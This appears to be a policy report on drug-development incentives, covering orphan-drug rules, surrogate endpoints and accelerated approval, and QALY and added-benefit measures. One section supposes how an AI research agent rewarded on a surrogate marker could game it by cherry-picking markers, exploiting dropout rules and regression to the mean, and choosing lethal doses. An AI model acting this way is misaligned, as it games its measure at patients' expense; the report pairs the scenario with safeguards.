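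The cost-recovery test probably matters less, because so few companies use it. Based on the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, about 40% of the full cost of a drug comes from work before human trials. Halving the cost of that work would cut the total by a fifth, from $879 million to roughly $700 million. A drug expected to earn $800 million would then cover its costs, which it would not have done before. A company could still qualify improperly by quoting the old industry average instead of its own costs, so the FDA should ask for the company's actual accounts.

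### The FDA's rare-disease frameworks

During 2026 the FDA also worked on the evidence it requires for rare diseases, starting from 2025 principles for genetic diseases that generally affect fewer than 1,000 Americans. The FDA explained that under these principles, one well-controlled study plus supporting evidence can be enough. The agency keeps this process separate from orphan designation, so a drug that uses it does not automatically get the rewards tied to that designation.

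In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on treatments tailored to very few patients, sometimes only one, for whom randomised trials are not feasible. It mainly concerns gene editing and drugs that act on RNA. A company must identify the fault that causes the disease, show that the treatment acts on it, confirm that the edit or other change took place, and compare the results with good records of untreated patients. Traditional approval requires that patients improve or that a biomarker known to predict improvement changes.

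The draft also lets a company put treatments for several mutations in the same gene into one application, and later add mutations that were not in the original trial. This is the reverse of slicing, because it combines tiny groups that share a cause. It also makes approval counts harder to interpret, because one approval could cover 12 mutations, while a company that filed separately would have 12 approvals for the same patients.

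The second framework is still mostly a plan, with no new rules to judge yet. The FDA (2026) announced its Rare Disease Framework Initiative on 14 October, with a white paper and a public meeting two weeks later. The FDA aims to match the evidence it requires to each disease, the type of product and the number of patients available. Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, quotes an analyst who thinks the initiative could leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

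Flexible standards make sense for a disease with 40 known patients, where a conventional trial may be impossible. But if the FDA relaxes its evidence standards for rare diseases while the rewards stay the same, companies have more to gain from making a disease look rare. The agency could limit this by reserving the flexible route for groups too small for a conventional trial. A subgroup of 150,000 patients is rare under the Act but easily large enough for one. Faster approval also leaves open who will pay for the treatments, a problem that Law360's *FDA Rare-Disease Push Leaves Insurer Payment Questions* raised in November.

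### Alternatives to the threshold

Congress or a funder could replace the threshold with a measure that better reflects how neglected a disease is, or keep it and limit what companies can earn by meeting it.

| Alternative | Data needed | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Count patients who had no treatment before | Independent patient numbers, a list of existing treatments for each disease, insurance records | Any funder for its own grants; Congress for the Act |
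| Add up all of a drug's uses | Checked patient numbers for every approved use, without double counting | Congress |
| Make companies repay rewards when sales are high | Audited sales, preferably divided by disease | Congress, with the tax authorities and Medicare to enforce it |

Counting previously untreated patients comes closest to the Act's purpose. The first drug for a disease with 5,000 patients would score 5,000, and the sixth drug for one with 150,000 well-treated patients would score zero. But companies that now have a reason to underestimate patient numbers would have a reason to overestimate them. They could also divide diseases into subgroups in a new way, by claiming that no treatment exists for "patients with marker X" when those patients do well on an ordinary drug. And a sixth drug that is much better than the first five would get no credit.

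The baseline is uncertain too. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), Kyle Diamantas writes that nearly 95% of rare-disease patients lack an approved treatment. People usually quote that figure for rare diseases, not patients. The two percentages could differ widely, because a small number of the diseases account for most of the patients. A funder would have to establish which one the figure describes before it could pay for progress. European lawmakers are similarly moving to link the length of exclusivity to unmet need, although Ding and colleagues doubt that this will much change where companies sell their drugs.

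Adding up the patients across all of a drug's uses would directly address slicing and collecting. The four groups of 150,000 would count as 600,000, and Humira would not qualify. But a drug with 150,000 patients would lose its rewards if the company added a disease with 60,000, so the company might decide not to pursue that disease. The 2022 Medicare law created a similar disincentive by limiting the exemption to one disease. Congress could soften the effect by reducing the rewards gradually as the total rises from 200,000 to, say, 400,000. The FDA probably couldn't do this alone, because the Catalyst ruling showed that courts will hold the agency to the wording of the Act.

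With sales-based repayment, companies would get help while a drug is risky and return some of it if the drug became a blockbuster. Repaying only the tax credit would achieve little, because the $29 million in the earlier example is about two days of Medicare spending on Keytruda in 2023. The repayment would also have to reflect the value of exclusivity and the exemption from negotiation.

High sales are also weak evidence of gaming. Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug Trikafta brings in around $10 billion a year, yet the disease is rare by any definition and the drug has greatly improved the lives of people who have it. Congress could avoid penalising such drugs by counting only sales for common diseases. Medicare could estimate those sales from the diagnoses on its insurance claims, but private insurers would have to supply the same information, and doctors don't always record which disease a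 prescription is for.

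## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Regulators frequently accept a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure or tumour shrinkage, in place of a clinical endpoint, which directly measures how patients feel, function or survive. A company can therefore often win approval, and any rare-disease rewards that come with it, without showing that patients live longer or feel better.

Surrogate endpoints are attractive because they can shorten trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only six for 20% to relapse or die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could finish in about half the time. But a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint without helping patients.

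### Why a good predictor can be a poor surrogate

Doctors usually learn what a marker predicts by following patients and seeing, for example, whether those with high levels die sooner. A drug that lowers a marker that predicts death may not prevent deaths, just as paracetamol can lower a fever without curing the infection that causes it.

Buyse and colleagues explain why a drug's effect on a marker may not predict its effect on survival. Fitter patients tend to have better marker levels and longer lives, so the two can be correlated even if the marker has no influence on survival. A drug can also affect survival by a route that bypasses the marker, for instance by damaging the heart. And doctors may act on the marker, for instance by giving stronger treatment to patients whose tumours haven't responded. Those patients may then catch up, which would hide a real difference between two drugs.

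Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients with a heart condition die each year, and that lowering a marker by 10% prevents five of those deaths. Drugs A and B both lower the marker by 10%, but drug B also has other effects that kill eight patients per 1,000.

| | Fall in marker | Deaths prevented through the marker | Deaths from other effects | Total deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
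| Drug A | 10% | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Drug B | 10% | 5 | 8 | 53 |

Drug B improves the marker but raises deaths by three per 1,000. The biology behind the marker is correct, yet a trial that measured only the marker couldn't show the difference between the two drugs.

The harm is also hard to detect later. If the marker's standard deviation between patients is 20% of its average, a trial needs about 63 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 10% fall. Detecting the three extra deaths would take about 85,000 patients per group.

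### The Prentice criteria and trial-level association

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out formal conditions for a valid surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, give the mathematics, which amounts to three requirements:

- The marker predicts the clinical outcome.
- Any effect of the drug on the marker brings a corresponding effect on the clinical outcome.
- The marker captures the drug's whole effect on the outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's marker level, knowing whether the patient took the drug adds nothing to the prediction.

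The last requirement can be written as

risk of death (given marker and treatment) = risk of death (given marker alone).

Drug B fails this requirement because a patient on drug B has a higher risk than an untreated patient with the same marker level. The requirement is also very hard to verify because, as Buyse and colleagues note, estimating how much of a drug's effect passes through the marker depends on untestable assumptions.

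Statisticians therefore rely more on trial-level association. They collect randomised trials that measured both the marker and the clinical outcome, then plot the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the marker, with one point per trial. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the marker effects account for. It ranges from 0 (the marker is useless for prediction) to 1 (the points lie exactly on a line).

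Breast cancer trials show that a marker can predict patients' outcomes without predicting a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Patients who have no remaining cancer at surgery after taking drugs beforehand later relapse or die at less than half the rate of those who still have cancer. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of cancer-free patients barely predicted its effect on later relapse and death (R² = 0.03). Relapse or death after surgery was a much better surrogate for death in HER2-positive breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials with 21,480 patients.

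IQWiG, the German assessment institute, considers a surrogate proven only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85, and disproven if the upper end is 0.7 or less. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) calls these cut-offs arbitrary but useful. Even the better breast cancer marker narrowly misses the strict standard for proof, because the interval for its R² starts at 0.67, which corresponds to an R of about 0.82.

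A high R² can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies, once looked like a nearly perfect surrogate for overall survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. By then, patients had more treatments available after their tumours grew, which may have weakened the link. A drug that works in a new way can also break the link, since its side effects may differ from those of any drug in the earlier trials.

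### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal heart rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* relays the philosopher Holman's argument that drug companies' financial interests had badly biased research in this field.

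Enrolment began at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before the main trial, each patient tried the drugs in an open-label phase, and only those whose extra beats responded could continue. Everyone who entered the main comparison had therefore succeeded on the surrogate. The investigators randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

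NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo had died.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

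The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in less than a year, mostly of the kind they were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They continued to test a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too widely, to heart conditions that the trial didn't include. That is a reasonable caution about flecainide, but the surrogate was still misleading in the patients for whom doctors had justified the treatment, because it improved while the drug harmed them.

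### Accelerated approval

The FDA accepts surrogates in two ways. For full approval, it accepts markers that it regards as established, such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease, and the company doesn't have to prove anything further about efficacy. For drugs that treat serious conditions, it can grant accelerated approval based on a marker that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval into a full one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

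Accelerated approval grew out of the HIV crisis, when patients were dying while waiting for conventional trials. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) reviewed the pathway for ICER, an American institute that assesses the value of medicines. They report that the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

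### The record in cancer

Cancer drugs provide the largest body of evidence. The usual surrogates are progression-free survival and response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) examined all 392 FDA approvals for cancer uses from September 2006 to January 2023. The FDA based 78% of them on a surrogate.

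| What happened | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved because patients lived longer | 87 | 22% |
| Approved on a surrogate, later shown to lengthen life | 38 | 10% |
| Approved on a surrogate, later tested, no survival benefit shown | 109 | 28% |
| Approved on a surrogate, effect on survival never tested | 130 | 33% |
| Withdrawn (all but one approved on a surrogate) | 28 | 7% |

Of the 147 surrogate-based approvals that researchers later tested, only 26% showed a survival benefit. The researchers were generous in counting one positive trial as enough, even if others were negative.

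The other 74% aren't all useless. Some trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. In others, patients in the comparison group switched to the new drug once their tumours grew, which hides the drug's effect on survival. A drug can also relieve symptoms without lengthening life, although Elbaz and colleagues cite earlier research that found this is uncommon.

In *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020) found that 64 (33%) of the FDA's 194 surrogate-based approvals between 1992 and 2019 used a marker for the first time in that type of cancer. They found no documented correlation between the marker and survival for 39 of those 64, and a high correlation for only three. Of the 64, 36 were full approvals, so the companies had no duty to confirm the benefit afterwards.

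Vinay Prasad, who later helped write the FDA's one-trial default, co-wrote both studies and the paper with Kemp. He is a long-standing critic of surrogates, so agreement among the three papers is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be. The counts come from public records that anyone can check.

*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compared company-funded and nonprofit drug trials published from 2013 to 2015. The two groups had similar results when they measured clinical endpoints. When they measured surrogates, the odds of a favourable outcome were 4.1 times higher with the tested drug than with the comparison in company-funded trials, and 1.7 times higher in nonprofit ones. It is more likely that companies are good at choosing markers their drugs can change than that they test better drugs, because better drugs should have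 produced a gap for clinical endpoints too. The trials covered different drugs, however, so the comparison can't prove this.

### Aducanumab and Elevidys

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Under the amyloid hypothesis, the plaques trigger inflammation that damages nerve cells, so removing the plaques should slow mental decline.

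Biogen rightly began with two large Phase 3 trials that measured patients' memory and daily functioning. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Biogen's later analysis of more complete data found slightly slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. The company applied for full approval anyway, and the FDA's outside advisers voted against it in November 2020.

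In June 2021 the FDA switched to accelerated approval, with plaque clearance as the surrogate. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare decided to pay for antibodies of this kind only if doctors collected further evidence. A congressional investigation reported in December 2022 that the FDA might have used accelerated approval to get around the weak clinical results. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

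A surrogate is supposed to substitute for clinical results until they are available. The FDA already had clinical results for aducanumab, and it turned to the surrogate, plaque reduction, because those results were unconvincing. This is the same fault as an agent choosing its outcome measure after seeing the data. Plaques may still have some value as a marker, but their record is poor. By Kaltenboeck and colleagues' count, companies have taken eight plaque-clearing antibodies through Phase 3, and although the antibodies strongly reduced plaques, only two, lecanemab and donanemab, showed some sign of slowing decline.

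Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, delivers a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin, the muscle protein that boys with the disease lack. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023, using the amount of the shortened protein in muscle as the surrogate endpoint. Because the treatment itself produces this protein, a rise in the amount shows that the gene is working but doesn't show that the muscles work better. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and untreated boys gained 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA still granted full approval for boys who could walk, partly because some secondary measures had improved, and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded a halt to shipments, then allowed them to resume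 for patients who could walk.

### Late trials and the 2022 reform

Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a confirmatory trial in which they might get a placebo. The company also keeps earning money while the trial is unfinished, so a company that suspects its drug doesn't work has a reason to go slowly. In 2022 federal inspectors looked at 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials and found 35 behind schedule. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials had missed their original deadlines. An extreme case is Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that won accelerated approval in 2009 and whose confirmatory trial should finish in 2030.

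The aducanumab affair pushed Congress to pass a law in late 2022 that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants accelerated approval. The law also gives the agency a faster way to withdraw drugs and makes companies report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

In their April 2026 report for ICER, Kaltenboeck and colleagues found clear improvement in how quickly accelerated approvals lead to full approval or withdrawal. For cancer uses, the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. The FDA withdrew six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. When the maker of the myeloma drug Pepaxto contested its withdrawal, the new procedure took seven months, compared with 30 months under the old procedure for Makena, a drug meant to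 prevent premature birth.

The reform can't explain all of the improvement, because much of this period came before it. Recent averages may also look too good, because trials still running have no completion time to include. RAPS's *Study Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty* (2024) describes 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval and withdrawn ten, but seven were still unresolved after 6.3 years.

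### What surrogates have achieved

The failures have to be weighed against the patients who would have died waiting for treatment. Accelerated approval brought HIV drugs to patients years earlier than trials that counted deaths could have. It did the same for imatinib, which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for decades. Kaltenboeck and colleagues consulted companies, payers and patient groups, who saw a large effect on the marker as a sign that a drug would succeed and a small effect as a warning. Exondys 51, an earlier Sarepta drug, won accelerated approval with dystrophin levels below 1% of normal, although key FDA staff had thought that at least 10% would be needed.

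AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* estimates that earlier access to cancer drugs gained about 263,000 life years for roughly 911,000 American patients, an average of about three and a half months each. The total ranges from 148,000 to 368,000 life years under different assumptions. Johnson & Johnson's *How the FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Extended Cancer Survival* discloses that the company, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the study.

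This estimate can be true even though few surrogate-based approvals later showed a survival benefit, because a few drugs that help many people a lot can account for most of the life years gained. ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* describes a separate study of Medicare patients that found a gain of 76,000 life years, over two-thirds of it from three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer. This approval route therefore seems to produce a few very good results and many poor ones, and a regulator that closed it to avoid the poor results would also delay the good ones.

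Surrogates may also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, note that companies usually file patents before human trials begin, so longer trials leave less time to sell the drug without competition. They compare two prostate cancer trials. A company paid for the three-year trial in patients with advanced disease, while the government paid for the 18-year trial in patients with early disease.

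The same pattern appears across all cancers. Between 1973 and 2011, nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom lived at least five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom lived that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities, so Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which the FDA allowed surrogates and trial length didn't depend on survival. Among these cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials. They also found that long trials deterred private funders more than public ones, which suggests that commercial pressure played a part. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer had relied on either surrogates or publicly funded trials.

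*What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019) presents an estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 life years because drugs were slow to reach the market. Survival improved faster in blood cancers, where surrogates are common, than in other cancers. The gap was 1.07 life years per patient, and multiplying it by the number of patients gives the total. The estimate is rough because survival in blood cancers may have improved faster for scientific reasons unrelated to surrogates. But even if surrogates explain only a quarter of the gap, the loss is over 200,000 life years for that year's patients.

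Williams concludes that regulators should allow *valid* surrogates. The evidence suggests that regulators currently use surrogates where they save the least time. Schnog, Samson and colleagues (2021), in *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology*, cite a median saving of about 11 months when trials measure progression-free survival instead of overall survival. The saving was about seven years in the early breast cancer example, yet 85% of the approvals that Elbaz and colleagues counted were for advanced or relapsed cancers.

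Kemp and Prasad complain that companies use surrogates to test drugs in patients at an earlier stage, where the market is larger, and so lose the time the surrogates could have saved. They compare two breast cancer drugs. Pertuzumab, tested on a surrogate in newly diagnosed patients with advanced disease, took 40 months to produce results. T-DM1, tested on survival in previously treated patients, took about as long. But Budish and colleagues found that companies neglect patients at earlier stages, so the shift could help those patients if the surrogate is good enough.

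### How an agent might exploit a surrogate

The evidence so far concerns people and companies. What follows is inference about a research agent that designs drugs and trials and is rewarded when a surrogate endpoint improves.

Such an agent would probably favour diseases with an accepted marker that drugs can easily move. It would neglect conditions such as depression, where trials rely on patients' reports of how they feel. Within a disease, it would favour targets close to the marker. It could earn its reward more safely with a treatment that directly removes the marker, as aducanumab removes plaque, or produces it, as Elevidys does, than with one that acts on the underlying disease.

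The agent could also measure 20 markers in a small trial and propose the one that moved most, which would favour noisy markers as well as responsive ones. The FDA's record of accepting new markers suggests that such a proposal might succeed. The agent could also exploit the rules for handling dropouts. Kemp and Prasad discuss a trial in which the breast cancer drug everolimus lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months but did not lengthen overall survival. Patients who left because of side effects may have been sicker than average, and removing them from the count would have made the drug look better. Kemp and Prasad's group found that the benefit could disappear under different assumptions about these patients.

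In a trial without a comparison group, an AI agent could also make a drug look effective by enrolling people whose surrogate marker happened to be unusually high on the day of the test. If two readings from the same person have a correlation of 0.7, patients picked for a first reading 30% above average will be only about 21% above average at the second, even without treatment. The agent could count this fall as the drug's effect. A randomised comparison group would expose this, because its readings would fall too.

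Dose may be the most dangerous choice. Suppose that half a dose of drug B lowers the marker by 7%, which prevents 3.5 deaths per 1,000, while its other effects cause two, so the drug saves lives overall. An agent rewarded for lowering the marker would instead choose the full dose, which lowers it by 10% but causes three more deaths per 1,000 than it prevents. Companies already do something similar. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that cancer researchers have long used the highest dose patients can tolerate, which made sense for older chemotherapy but often adds only side effects with newer drugs.

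A company can close most of these loopholes by having people with no stake in the score set the marker, dose range, eligible patients and rule for dropouts before the search begins, as with registered analysis plans. These people should also hold out some measurements of harm, such as effects on heart rhythm and the liver, as a check.

### Three remedies

A regulator could accept only validated markers. This would block most current uses, since Kemp and Prasad cite a review in which only 15 of 65 pairings of a cancer surrogate with survival had a high correlation. It would also have kept out some of the best drugs, because nobody can validate a new marker until several trials have measured both the marker and the outcome. The rule makes more sense for full approvals, where no further trial will catch a mistake. There it would have stopped most of the 36 first-time uses that Chen and colleagues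 found. Regulators would need to repeat the validation every few years, given what happened in bowel cancer.

Requiring a confirmatory trial to be enrolling patients before approval preserves early access and addresses the main cause of delay. Kemp and Prasad would require full recruitment before approval, which would be safer but make patients wait longer. Either requirement is hard on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics, for example, whose drug Forzinity treats a disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling the priority review voucher it would receive on approval.

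The confirmatory trial also has to measure clinical benefit. Schnog and colleagues cite a study of 93 accelerated approvals for cancer uses. In that study, 39 confirmatory trials measured a surrogate again, either the same one or a different one, and only 19 reported longer survival. A company can therefore "confirm" a benefit without measuring it. Before it grants an accelerated approval, the FDA should name the clinical endpoint, the smallest worthwhile effect and the result that would lead to withdrawal. The Elevidys case shows why the agency would then have to keep to these criteria.

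Payers could also withhold part of the payment until the confirmatory trial succeeds. Suppose a drug sells for $400 million a year. A company that doubts its own drug now gains $400 million from each year it delays the trial. If payers withheld 60%, it would gain $160 million, while a company with a good drug would have a strong reason to finish the trial, because success would release the other $240 million a year. Payers like this idea, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that most manufacturers reject it, because small companies use early sales to fund the trial. Payers could instead pay in full and reclaim the money if the trial fails, but this doesn't work if the company has gone bankrupt.

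Holding money back also delays revenue, which, by Budish and colleagues' argument, discourages companies from working on early cancers and prevention. Payers could reduce this problem by placing the money in an independent account that earns interest, and by holding back a smaller share when the confirmatory trial must run for many years. They would still have to decide how much a confirmed benefit is worth.

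Of the three, the enrolment rule should come first, since US law already allows it and it delays patients' access only a little. Holding back payment is most useful when a large company's drug has a small effect on the marker, because the company can afford to wait and the drug has a high chance of failing.

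## Measures of health gain and added benefit

Payers who want to reward a confirmed benefit have to decide how large it is. Some estimate the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a drug adds, others grade its advantage over existing treatment, and a few tie payment to measured results. These measures come closer to the goal than any metric discussed so far, but they depend on choices that a company can try to influence.

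### How a QALY gain is calculated

NICE, the institute that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in most of its drug assessments. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the British public have judged how good or bad it would be to live in the health states these answers describe, and their judgements supply the quality weights. An economist multiplies the time patients spend in each health state by its weight, then adds up the results to get the QALYs.

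Here is an invented example for one patient with a serious heart condition:

| Treatment | Years lived | Average quality weight | QALYs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 3 | 0.55 | 1.65 | £10,000 |
| Existing drug | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 | £16,000 |
| New drug | 4.5 | 0.70 | 3.15 | £46,000 |

Compared with the existing drug, the new one adds 0.75 QALYs for an extra £30,000, or £40,000 per QALY. Compared with placebo, it adds 1.5 QALYs for £36,000, or £24,000 per QALY. NICE's usual limit is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the new drug looks like good value only if the company is allowed to use the placebo comparison, which credits the new drug with the health gain the old one already provides.

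NICE also discounts future costs and health by 3.5% a year, which the example leaves out. A QALY gained in 20 years counts about half as much as one gained now, so preventive drugs look less valuable. NICE may use 1.5% for treatments that restore people to near-full health for a very long time when they would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment.

The cost per QALY depends on a drug's price as well as its benefit, so a company can improve it by lowering the price. *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (Bone, 2026) reports that NICE's draft guidance in September 2026 turned down lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, even though NICE accepted that it reduces the risk more than daily pills do. The QALY gain is therefore more useful than the cost per QALY for judging an agent that designs drugs.

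The limit is a political choice. The health minister Ahmed (2026) told Parliament in *Medical Treatments* that the government raised it in 2026 from its previous range of £20,000 to £30,000, in line with a US–UK trade deal. Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) records that ministers also took the power to set the limit themselves. NICE expects the higher limit to let through three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. A funder that counted NICE recommendations would see this increase as progress, although the drugs would be no better.

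### Survival after the trial ends

Most trials end while many patients are still alive, so economists have to predict how long those patients will live. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* reports that NICE's cancer appraisals extended an average of 2.9 years of evidence to 25.2 years.

Suppose that after a three-year trial, 60% of patients on a new drug are alive, compared with 50% on the existing one. Both groups die at a steady rate during the trial, every year of life has a weight of 0.7, and the new drug costs £30,000 more. The result depends almost entirely on what happens next:

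| Assumption about the years after the trial | QALY gain | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.13 | £232,000 |
| Both groups die at the existing drug's rate | 0.43 | £69,000 |
| Each group keeps its own death rate for life | 1.08 | £28,000 |

All three rows use the same trial data, and the trial can't show whether the second or third assumption is right. Real appraisals have the same problem. When NICE appraised pembrolizumab (Keytruda) for cancer of the oesophagus, its committee found four survival models credible. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* reports that these models' estimates of the gain ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs per patient.

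NICE asks companies to present several scenarios, including one in which the drug has no further effect once treatment stops. But *A review of survival analysis methods used in NICE technology appraisals*, by Bell Gorrod, Kearns and colleagues, found that only four of 58 cancer appraisals followed all the recommendations for survival modelling.

Under a managed access agreement, patients get a drug while the company collects more evidence. Kang and Cairns (2022) report that longer follow-up under these agreements has largely resolved uncertainty about survival. NICE rigorously reassesses drugs in its Cancer Drugs Fund, which uses these agreements, but it rarely reviews other drugs as thoroughly, so most forecasts go unchecked. Companies may also gain by applying before their survival data are mature. Between 2018 and 2022, 56% of NICE's cancer recommendations relied on immature survival data,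 and in an earlier period NICE rejected no cancer drug that relied on such data.

Early survival forecasts can be too pessimistic. In cancer appraisals where forecasts could be checked against later results, they underestimated survival by an average of 0.4% to 2.7%.

### Quality weights and the disability objection

In August 2026 NICE adopted new quality weights, which generally give ill health a higher value than the old ones. Extending life therefore counts for more, and relieving symptoms counts for less. NICE had tested the change on 39 past decisions. The median cost per QALY fell by 12% for cancer drugs but rose by 59% for drugs that treat other conditions without extending life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis. The second figure comes from only 11 results.

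Lamb wrote *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) for the British drug industry's trade association, which fears that the change could restrict access to some drugs. NICE expects little effect on its recommendations because a small price cut would often be enough to offset the change. But a company that used QALYs to choose its projects would now have a reason to switch from migraine drugs to cancer drugs.

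Disability advocates object to the quality weights on principle. If a disabled person with a weight of 0.6 and another person with a weight of 0.9 each gain ten years of life, the disabled person's gain counts as six QALYs and the other's as nine. The weights also come from the general public, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders do.

These objections have influenced American law. A 2010 law bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY limit to decide what to cover. The 2022 law on price negotiation also bars it from using evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

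Giving every year of life the same weight would fix this problem, but a drug would then get no credit for relieving a disability. ICER, the American institute, therefore publishes a second measure alongside the QALY, called equal value of life years. It counts every *added* year as about 0.85, the average for the general population, and still credits improvements during the years that patients would have lived anyway. Each person in the example would get 8.5. Its weakness is that a drug that adds ten years in poor health gets the same credit for those years as one that adds ten years in good health.

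NICE keeps the QALY but multiplies the gain by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. This often helps disabled people but doesn't remove the difference between six and nine. NICE also accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out under the new weights.

Defenders of QALYs reply that a health system with a fixed budget has to choose between patients, and that without an explicit measure it would make the same choices less openly. This is a good argument for measuring health gain, but it doesn't justify how the QALY treats disability. The developer of an AI agent can partly avoid the dispute by reporting extra years of life and changes in quality of life separately.

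### Added-benefit ratings in Germany and France

Germany and France rate a drug's advantage over existing treatment without converting it to QALYs. In Germany, the company submits its evidence when it launches the drug. G-BA, the decision-making committee, names the comparison treatment. IQWiG usually assesses the evidence within three months, and G-BA decides three months later. G-BA rates the added benefit as major, considerable, minor, impossible to quantify or not proven, and can also find the drug worse than the comparison treatment. A separate label shows how certain the evidence is.

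IQWiG rates added benefit using the end of the 95% confidence interval least favorable to the drug. For deaths, the benefit is major if the risk reduction at that end is more than 15%, considerable if it is more than 5%, and minor if there is any smaller reduction. The rating guides price negotiations. A drug with no proven added benefit generally can't cost more than the treatment it was compared with.

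German law makes an exception for orphan drugs, treating their added benefit as proven until yearly sales pass €30 million. A company that has divided a disease into rare subgroups could therefore gain here too.

In France, a committee of the health authority HAS gives each drug two ratings. One covers its medical value and largely determines what share of the price public insurance pays. The other measures improvement over existing treatment on a five-level scale, from I (major) to V (none). A level V drug can be reimbursed only if it saves money.

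### The ESMO scale for cancer drugs

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has published a scale for grading cancer drugs since 2015. Treatments that aim to cure are graded from A (best) to C, and others from 5 (best) to 1. ESMO regards grades A, B, 5 and 4 as substantial benefit.

The thresholds depend on how long patients live without the new drug. Under the 2017 version, when median survival on standard treatment is 12 months or less, a drug can earn a 4 if it adds at least three months and its hazard ratio (the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on standard treatment) is 0.65 or less. Better quality of life can raise a grade, and serious side effects can lower it. A drug that has only delayed tumour growth starts at 3 or below.

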